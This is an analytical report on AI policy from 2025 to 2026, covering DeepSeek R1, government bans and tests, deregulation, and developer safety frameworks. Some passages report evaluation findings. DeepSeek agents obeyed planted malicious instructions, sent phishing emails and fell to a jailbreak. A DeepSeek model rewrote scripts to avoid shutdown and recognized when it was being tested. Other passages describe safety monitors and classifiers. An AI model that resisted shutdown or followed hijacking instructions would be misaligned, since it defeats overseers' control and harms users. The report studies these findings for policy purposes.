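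*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) argued that this was only a small part of what DeepSeek had spent. It estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, shared with the hedge fund that founded it, and had spent about $1.6 billion in total on servers. The two figures are compatible, because the smaller one is the rent for a single training run and the larger one is the price of hardware also used for research, serving customers and financial trading.

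Epoch AI considered the reported training cost plausible. It estimated the computation from the number of parameters the model uses at a time (37 billion) and the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data (14.8 trillion):

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

DeepSeek V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. R1's extra training added only about 5% to V3's chip hours. A regulator who relied on either threshold alone would have missed a model close to the frontier.

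Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that even the low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, and that V3 was worse than year-old American models by a further factor of two. On that trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models. In his view, what was new was that a Chinese company had been first to show the expected saving. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but his argument doesn't depend on doubting DeepSeek's own figures.

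### The market fall of 27 January

Investors reacted a week after R1's release and a month after V3's. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, which erased $592.7 billion of its market value, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). Bloomberg, in a report published by The Edge Singapore, put the loss at $589 billion, more than twice the previous one-day record for any company. The Nasdaq index fell by 3.1% and the S&P 500 by 1.5%. By that day DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

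The fall is good evidence that R1 came as a surprise, but it reveals little about what R1 meant for the industry. Amodei called the fall "baffling", because AI companies had so far responded to cheaper training by spending more on larger models. 27 January is probably a better date for the trigger of government reactions than R1's release date, because most politicians had little reason to notice the model before then.

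### Official reactions by type

The table lists ten measures and proposals from the three months after R1's release. Fortune (2025), GZERO Media and The News International's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* reported most of the restrictions on the app.

| Type | Place and date (2025) | Measure | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Italy, end of January | Order blocking DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data | Handling of personal data |
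| Data protection | South Korea, mid-February | Halt to new downloads | Handling of personal data |
| Device ban | Taiwan, by early February | Ban for public-sector workers and key infrastructure | National security |
| Device ban | Australia, 4 February | Ban on all federal government devices | "Unacceptable" security risk |
| Device ban | South Korea, 6 February | Bans by several ministries | Security and collection of user data |
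| Device ban | New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia, by mid-February | Bans on state-owned devices | Chinese access to data |
| Device ban (proposed) | US House of Representatives, February | No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | National security |
| Trade and research ties (proposed) | US Senate, 29 January | Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban trade in AI technology and joint AI research with China | Keeping American money and technology from helping a rival |
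| Export control | United States, April | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, a version made for China | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| Public investment | European Union, 11 February | Plan to mobilize €200 billion of public and private money for AI | Making Europe a leader in AI |

None of the ten cited a dangerous capability in R1, such as skill at hacking or willingness to help with biological weapons. Seven were about personal data or the security of government systems, and the other three were about China's or Europe's position in AI. The list isn't complete, and the cases aren't independent, since each government could see what the others had done.

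Governments could have argued that R1 might help people make weapons, but they chose a different argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed how DeepSeek's model would generate information about bioweapons in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. DeepSeek also acknowledged in a later version of the R1 paper that people could trick the model into producing plans for making explosives, and that further training could remove its protections.

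Italy's order and South Korea's halt to downloads belong on the top rung of the response ladder, so by that measure alone the reaction was strong. But neither was a response to dangerous capability, and nor was Italy's 2023 action against ChatGPT.

### What the American tests measured

On 30 September 2025 the US government published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists findings on six subjects.

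- Performance: the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- Cost: one American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average.
- Hijacking: agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations they sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
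- Jailbreaking: with a common trick for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Political content: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.
- Adoption: downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

CAISI measured hacking ability, and the government presented DeepSeek's lower score as a shortcoming, although the same score would have been reassuring in an assessment of danger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". The hijacking and jailbreaking tests measured risks to users and the public, so the evaluation was partly a safety assessment and partly a report on the race with China.

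CAISI tested a newer model in April 2026 and estimated, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. On benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, however, V4 looked level with models only two months old. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where V4 solves half. CAISI also found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the agency was only looking for results that favored American models.

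Later American tests gave more attention to misuse, which the measures of early 2025 had ignored. NIST reported that when CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, it checked whether the model's safeguards would block help with cyberattacks and sensitive biological questions. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) jointly tested the hacking ability of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

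### The case for the security measures

Many of the restrictions were reasonable even though they had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' information on servers in China, where the authorities can compel companies to hand over data. A civil servant who pasted a confidential document into the app would have sent it there. Banning the app from official devices caused governments very little inconvenience, since their staff could use other chatbots.

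Italy's regulator had already blocked the American ChatGPT under the same law, so hostility to a Chinese product does not fully explain its order against DeepSeek. CAISI's tests later supported some of the security concerns. They are better evidence against using DeepSeek's models as agents with access to email and passwords than against using the chatbot that governments banned. The tests also came too late to justify the bans when officials adopted them.

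However, the bans did little about dangerous capability, because everyone outside government could still download the weights. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that the model broke safety rules much more often without external guardrails than through a guarded service. It rewrote scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, though these figures are uncertain because the model often recognized that it was being tested. If R1 differed in the same way, the bans covered the service, which sent data to China but was otherwise safer than the weights alone.

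### What R1 can have caused

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the market fell. The Republican platform had promised the revocation in July 2024, so R1 cannot have caused it. Trump also signed his order commissioning a new AI plan before the market fell, on 23 January.

R1 clearly caused the device bans, which named DeepSeek and followed within weeks. It probably also led to the American testing programme. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and CAISI published its results on DeepSeek two months later.

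R1's effect on chip exports is less certain. Amodei called for a ban on H20 sales in January, and the US government began requiring licences for them in April, but it had been tightening chip controls since 2022 and might have done so anyway. By July it had told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. The EU's investment plan is also weak evidence of R1's influence, because the EU had been planning shared computing centres for AI since 2024.

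R1's largest effect may have been on how politicians justified decisions they already favoured. On the day of the market fall, Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. From then on, including at the Paris AI summit two weeks later, anyone who wanted fewer rules could point to a Chinese model that had nearly caught up with American ones. This would have made deregulation easier to defend and harder to reverse, but deregulation began too early for R1 to have caused it.

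### Why one advance can push policy in opposite directions

Commentators drew opposite policy conclusions from R1 within days. Amodei argued that cheaper training made chips more valuable to China, so the United States should enforce its export controls more strictly. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, so broad controls were counterproductive. It recommended domestic investment and an "innovation-friendly" regulatory climate. Amodei and Brookings both accepted that R1 was impressive but disagreed about whether denying chips to a rival slows it down.

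Both were reacting to a competition shock. R1 was no more capable than o1. A month earlier, Google had released a cheaper reasoning model that, according to Patel and colleagues, beat R1 on the few benchmarks Google reported, but it attracted little attention. Meta and the French company Mistral had already released open-weight models. R1's Chinese origin is therefore the best explanation for the official reaction, though the free app helped. Amodei suspected that users were also fascinated by seeing the model's reasoning, which o1 hid.

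A simple equation shows why capability alone cannot predict the direction of policy:

$$H = aD - bC$$

$H$ is the pressure for stricter rules on a country's own developers, $D$ is the danger officials perceive in an advance, and $C$ is the threat they perceive to their country's lead. The positive weights $a$ and $b$ are how much officials care about the danger and the threat, respectively. Suppose both weights are 1 and officials put a new model's danger at 2. If a domestic company makes the model, $C$ might be 0, so $H = 2 - 0 = 2$. If a rival makes the same model and $C$ is 6, $H = 2 - 6 = -4$, which means pressure to loosen the rules. These numbers are invented, but $H$ changes sign even though the model's capabilities are the same in both cases.

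After R1, governments restricted a rival's products, while some of them became less willing to restrict their own companies. Lowering $P(t)$, the receptivity of those in power, in the response function cannot capture this difference, because that would weaken every kind of response. A forecaster needs separate response functions for rules on domestic developers and measures against foreign ones, and has to record who made each advance as well as its size.

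## The deregulatory turn of 2025 and early 2026

Between January 2025 and March 2026, the United States, the European Union and Britain largely stopped adding to the measures of 2023 and began to reverse some of them. The American government revoked its main executive order on AI and tried to keep the states from regulating in its place. The EU moved to postpone part of its AI Act, and Britain delayed a law it had promised. But outside the United States, governments removed little that dealt with catastrophic risk, and American and British officials kept testing frontier models.

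### Executive Order 14110 and what outlasted it

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A letter from the White House (2025) to the Speaker of the House gives the dates of the signing and the revocation. The order reached its first anniversary after 366 days, because 2024 was a leap year, and lasted another 82:

$$366 + 82 = 448 \text{ days}$$

With the 12-month decay time used as an example earlier, a response would keep exp(−448/365), or about 29%, of its strength after 448 days. The order instead kept its full legal force until the last day, then lost all of it.

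Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan. Because the order required a review instead of cancelling everything, several parts of Biden's policy survived in some form.

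- Testing agreements: the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that the American AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These depended on the companies' consent, so the revocation did not in itself cancel them.
- The institute: it got a new name and kept its testing role. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, told it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers.
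- DNA screening: the plan again asked for federally funded scientists to use only suppliers that screen orders, and wanted the government to enforce this instead of trusting voluntary assurances.
- Rules for the government's own use of AI: Trump told the budget office to revise Biden's two memoranda within 60 days. The AI Now Institute complained that the new versions mainly sped up purchasing.
- The compute threshold: California kept the order's figure in SB 53.

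The main provision lost was the requirement that developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests. Because this was the part of the order most relevant to catastrophic risk, counting the programmes that survived would understate the loss.

The Action Plan also suggests that the administration rejected regulation more firmly than it rejected the idea that AI could be dangerous. The plan called for agencies to repeal rules that hindered AI, and for references to misinformation, diversity and climate change to be removed from the government's AI risk framework. But it also warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it recommended research on controlling AI and on understanding how models work internally. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations*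 (2025) nonetheless described the plan as downplaying many of the potential threats.

### The fight over state laws

With no federal rules in place, the states became the main source of binding American law on AI. In mid-2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, attached to Trump's budget bill. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100, with almost 1,000 more proposals pending. The Senate's version used $500 million in new broadband funding to give states a financial reason to comply.

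White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the measure, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, as Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports. Some Republican senators thought their states had valuable AI laws, while others worried about the internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

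Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on child safety and privacy, negotiated a compromise with the moratorium's sponsor, Ted Cruz. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it early on 1 July 2025.

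That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Thom Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so even Cruz voted to remove it. Most supporters had evidently given up once the compromise collapsed. The White House returned to the issue within weeks, though a forecaster who took the vote as a measure of senators' views would have expected it to disappear. The White House Action Plan proposed restricting AI-related funding for states with burdensome rules, but said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". Just Security objected that the plan would pay states to have no standards, when Congress normally pays them to adopt federal ones.

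CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* counts at least two failed attempts in Congress before Trump acted alone on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relied on indirect pressure. Trump ordered

- the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws,
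- the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days,
- officials to withhold some broadband money from states on that list, and to consider making other grants depend on a promise not to enforce such laws, and
- the heads of two federal commissions to look for ways in which federal rules could override state ones.

The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. But the Commerce Department's list also had to cover laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the government could try to argue that a transparency law such as SB 53 does this. Trump also told his advisers to draft federal legislation, and to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

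The White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal regulator for AI. If Congress had enacted all of this, California and New York would probably have lost their frontier AI laws, and no comparable federal law would have replaced them.

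The framework's only recommendation on frontier risk was that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand the most capable models and plan for potential concerns. CSET pointed out that the framework was not binding and thought Congress was unlikely to pass it unchanged. Blackburn had published a rival draft two days earlier. It would override only state laws that conflicted with it and would impose a duty of care on developers.

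By then the campaign against state regulation had produced a failed moratorium, an executive directive and a list of requests. SB 53 had taken effect in January 2026 as planned. Federal pressure may have helped soften New York's law, but it did not stop the governor from signing it.

### The European delay

The EU first pulled back from AI regulation in February 2025, when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which dealt with compensation for harm caused by AI. In November the Commission published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. The European Parliament backed a delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied.

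| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own, as in hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
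| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delays of 12 and 16 months affect software that helps decide who gets a job or a school place, and AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models did not change. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stressed that the change was neither a suspension of the Act nor wholesale deregulation.

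The amendment also brought closer supervision for some frontier developers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising products built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Coding the whole amendment as deregulation would get the direction of change wrong for the companies that matter most to catastrophic risk.

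The legislators' official reason for the delay was that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, because the technical standards companies needed and the national bodies that would check compliance were both late. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* also presents the law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". These motives are compatible, and the standards really were late, but that cannot explain the withdrawal of the liability directive.

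### Britain's missing bill

Britain had no frontier AI law to repeal. In August 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus 2025), a Lawfare analysis, reported that the Labour government was still delaying legislation. The government had meanwhile published an AI Opportunities Action Plan.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had pledged in 2023 that it would study bias and misinformation. Months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and took on the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Both institutes still test models for dangerous abilities, so the new names reflect a change in politics more than a change in testing.

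| What happened | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repealed or withdrawn | Biden's order, with its reporting duty | Proposed liability directive | Nothing in force |
| Delayed | Nothing comparable | Rules on high-risk systems | Promised bill on the most capable models |
| Renamed | AI Safety Institute | Nothing comparable | AI Safety Institute |
| Left standing | Government testing; state laws such as SB 53 | Duties on general-purpose models | Government testing |

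### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits show how governments' public priorities changed. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration that put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. France called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. India called the next meeting, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit, again leaving "safety" out of the title.

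The Paris statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counted 58 signatories on the day, including China, and CSIS later counted 61 countries and regional blocs. Paris had about twice as many signatories as Bletchley, but the United States and Britain, which had announced the first two safety institutes, refused to sign.

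The United States and Britain had different reasons for refusing to sign. In his Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but a British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Taken at face value, that complaint means Britain thought the text too weak on at least one kind of risk, so it would be a mistake to count both refusals as opposition to AI safety.

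Kraus looked for the same shift in the records of the G7, a group of large democracies. Kraus mostly relied on a close reading of statements from 1982 onwards, but also made one word check, which found that "safety" does not appear in the leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity of June 2025. The documents of 2016 to 2018 were mainly enthusiastic, with some mention of risk. After ChatGPT, G7 governments wrote a voluntary code of conduct in 2023 that covered biological threats and models that replicate themselves. The texts of 2024 covered both risks and benefits. In 2025 the leaders worried mainly about AI's effect on power grids and the risk that some people would be excluded from its benefits.

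This is good evidence that the emphasis changed, but only a rough measure of how much. Kraus gives no word counts for other years, and a code of conduct for developers will naturally mention danger more often than a statement about prosperity. Checking for particular words can also mislead. Kraus treats the Paris summit as part of the retreat, yet its declaration called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). The longer history is more useful because it suggests that concern about risk rose after ChatGPT and then fell back towards its earlier level.

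### Why governments turned

The change of government best explains the timing of deregulation in the United States. The Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. The change explains much less elsewhere. France, which had proposed adding general-purpose models to the AI Act, opposed binding rules for them in late 2023, a year before Trump's election. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" three days after the election, but they were following up reports on Europe's economy that they had already taken up in October 2024. Britain's new government came to power promising more regulation than its predecessor but still had not introduced any.

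The mood on AI regulation in the United States had begun to change before 2025. The AI Now Institute points to an October 2024 speech in which Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the government as an enabler of AI companies. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed one of the country's major AI laws in 2024 and supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws a year later.

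The evidence that attention faded is weaker. The states would not have had nearly 1,000 proposals on AI if politicians had lost interest. Kraus notes from Ipsos polls that public opinion became more favourable between 2022 and 2024. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 10 percentage points in France and Germany and 4 in the United States. Attention seems to have shifted from AI's dangers to its benefits more than it declined.

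Economic worry explains the deregulatory turn best in Europe. The Council traces the EU's simplification drive, which also covers farming, chemicals and cars, to Enrico Letta's and Mario Draghi's reports on Europe's economy. Forecasters should therefore not treat the whole delay as a reaction to AI. In the United States, the same worry centered on a race with China that was already under way when DeepSeek's R1 intensified it. Lobbying also contributed on both sides of the Atlantic.

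These causes overlap, because the Trump administration lobbied against implementation of the AI Act and threatened tariffs over foreign rules on American technology companies. The American and European retreats are therefore not independent evidence of how quickly concern about AI fades.

### Were the rules premature?

Supporters of the turn had a serious argument that the rules of 2023 came too early. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, set out one version before Trump took office, as advice to people who wanted more safety policy. ChatGPT made politicians willing to act before AI could do the harm that most worried researchers. Rules written then impose burdens immediately but bring benefits only if the danger arrives. People who give vivid warnings also lose credibility when the predicted harm fails to appear on time. Leicht's example was AI-assisted pathogens,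 where later evidence suggested that the current risk was smaller than some officials had believed.

Early rules can also fit later technology badly. Kraus points out that legislators who require a model to be tested once, before release, are assuming that training ends when use begins, but future systems may go on learning. Waiting lets legislators write rules for systems that already exist.

The case against state laws rests partly on separate arguments. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so one strict state can set the terms for the other 49. Large companies can afford lawyers to follow dozens of different laws, but start-ups often cannot. Governor Glenn Youngkin gave this reason when he vetoed an AI bill in Virginia, according to the James Madison Institute. Supporters of deregulation add that American rules do not bind Chinese developers, so if the rules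 slow American companies, people may end up using models with weaker safeguards. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek gave that worry some support. Delay could also harm people if AI would otherwise have led to better medicines or safer cars.

Much of this argument is sound, but it does not justify everything governments did. The objection to fifty different laws supports a single national standard, but the White House asked Congress to remove state rules on AI development without proposing federal ones. SB 53 spares smaller developers most of its duties, so the burden on start-ups is small. Biden's reporting duty was also a way to gather the evidence a government would need if it wanted to wait before regulating.

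The claim that rules were premature also weakened over time, because measured risk was rising while the federal government was still trying to remove rules. Leicht had advised waiting until the risks were more tangible. In May 2025, six weeks before the Senate voted on the moratorium, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it was concerned that a new model might help people make biological weapons. In February 2026, six weeks before the White House published its framework, OpenAI treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity for the first time.

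Officials had some reason to discount these results. The companies were testing their own products, and both acted as a precaution, without proof that their models had reached the relevant threshold. But the government did not have to rely on the companies' word, because it had told CAISI in the Action Plan to test for the same dangers.

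## How AI developers adopted and then revised their safety frameworks

While governments were dropping or delaying rules in 2025, the leading AI developers still had published safety frameworks. These frameworks are the closest thing in this record to a response function written in advance. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards because of what their frameworks required. But developers kept rewriting these documents, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

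### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow the same steps.

1. The company picks a catastrophe, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold: the level of skill at which a model would make that catastrophe much more likely.
2. It tests new models for that skill, trying hard to bring out their full ability, since a badly prompted model looks safer than it is.
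3. If a model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of danger. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well.

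The fixed date in OpenAI's definition matters because if the company compared each model with the previous year's, each increase in danger might look harmless while the total grew.

The frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic (2023) gave similar figures in its first policy. Both companies' thresholds are far higher than those in California's SB 53.

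### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones, and left the higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its "commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind.

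OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned a practice of three companies into an international norm. The companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

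Twelve companies had safety frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and OpenAI credits both Anthropic and Meta for parts of its 2025 version, so these were not twelve independent decisions.

### The safeguards of 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. In one of its tests, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards, though the test did not prove that it had.

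Anthropic had described its planned protections in October 2024, on a page it still maintains (Anthropic 2026). The plan had four layers: limits on who could use a less restricted model, smaller AI models called classifiers that screen prompts and answers as they appear and block dangerous material about weapons, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a procedure for closing newly discovered jailbreaks. The company also tightened security around the model's weights.

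Two months later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having reached the "High" threshold in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a second model checked them for dangerous answers. In August OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating.

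These two cases are the best evidence in the record that a capability test can trigger caution without a scandal, an election or a new law. The safeguards were in place at launch, so the lag was zero. Both companies reacted to uncertainty about danger, a lower bar than measured danger. But neither had to give up a model, and Anthropic (2026) later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if compliance meant falling a year behind its rivals.

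Anthropic's thresholds still influenced its releases in 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the underlying model could help someone make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It released Fable to the public with biological safeguards and restricted Mythos, which has fewer of these safeguards, to vetted users. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

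### OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise

OpenAI's 2023 framework set four risk levels in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version has two thresholds, High and Critical, and three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for research and dropped persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing for disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

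OpenAI retained its promise to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical capability level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Read literally, this is now a firmer commitment than Anthropic's, but it applies only at a very high level of capability. For self-improvement, one test is whether AI lets OpenAI make a model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

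The new version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. The check on overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is on the market, each further developer can argue that its own model adds little risk, and if they all do so, the total may still rise a lot.

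The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex stems from the layout of a table in this version of OpenAI's framework. The table requires safeguards against misalignment when a model rated High in cybersecurity is in large-scale internal use. It mentions long-range autonomy only in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk.

Google DeepMind both tightened and loosened its framework. In February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each of its thresholds and added a section on models that deceive their developers. But it wrote that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

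### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this language on 24 February 2026. The commitment had lasted 889 days, about twice as long as Biden's executive order on AI.

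Anthropic's restrictions had never been absolute. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause to the first version of its safety framework, which let the company loosen them in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, set a considerably lower bar by letting Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

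Anthropic replaced its old promise with two narrower ones. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the company commits to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is controlling the risk well, in which case Anthropic must match them.

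That leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation most likely to tempt a company to cut corners. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, which counts only as a statement on the response ladder.

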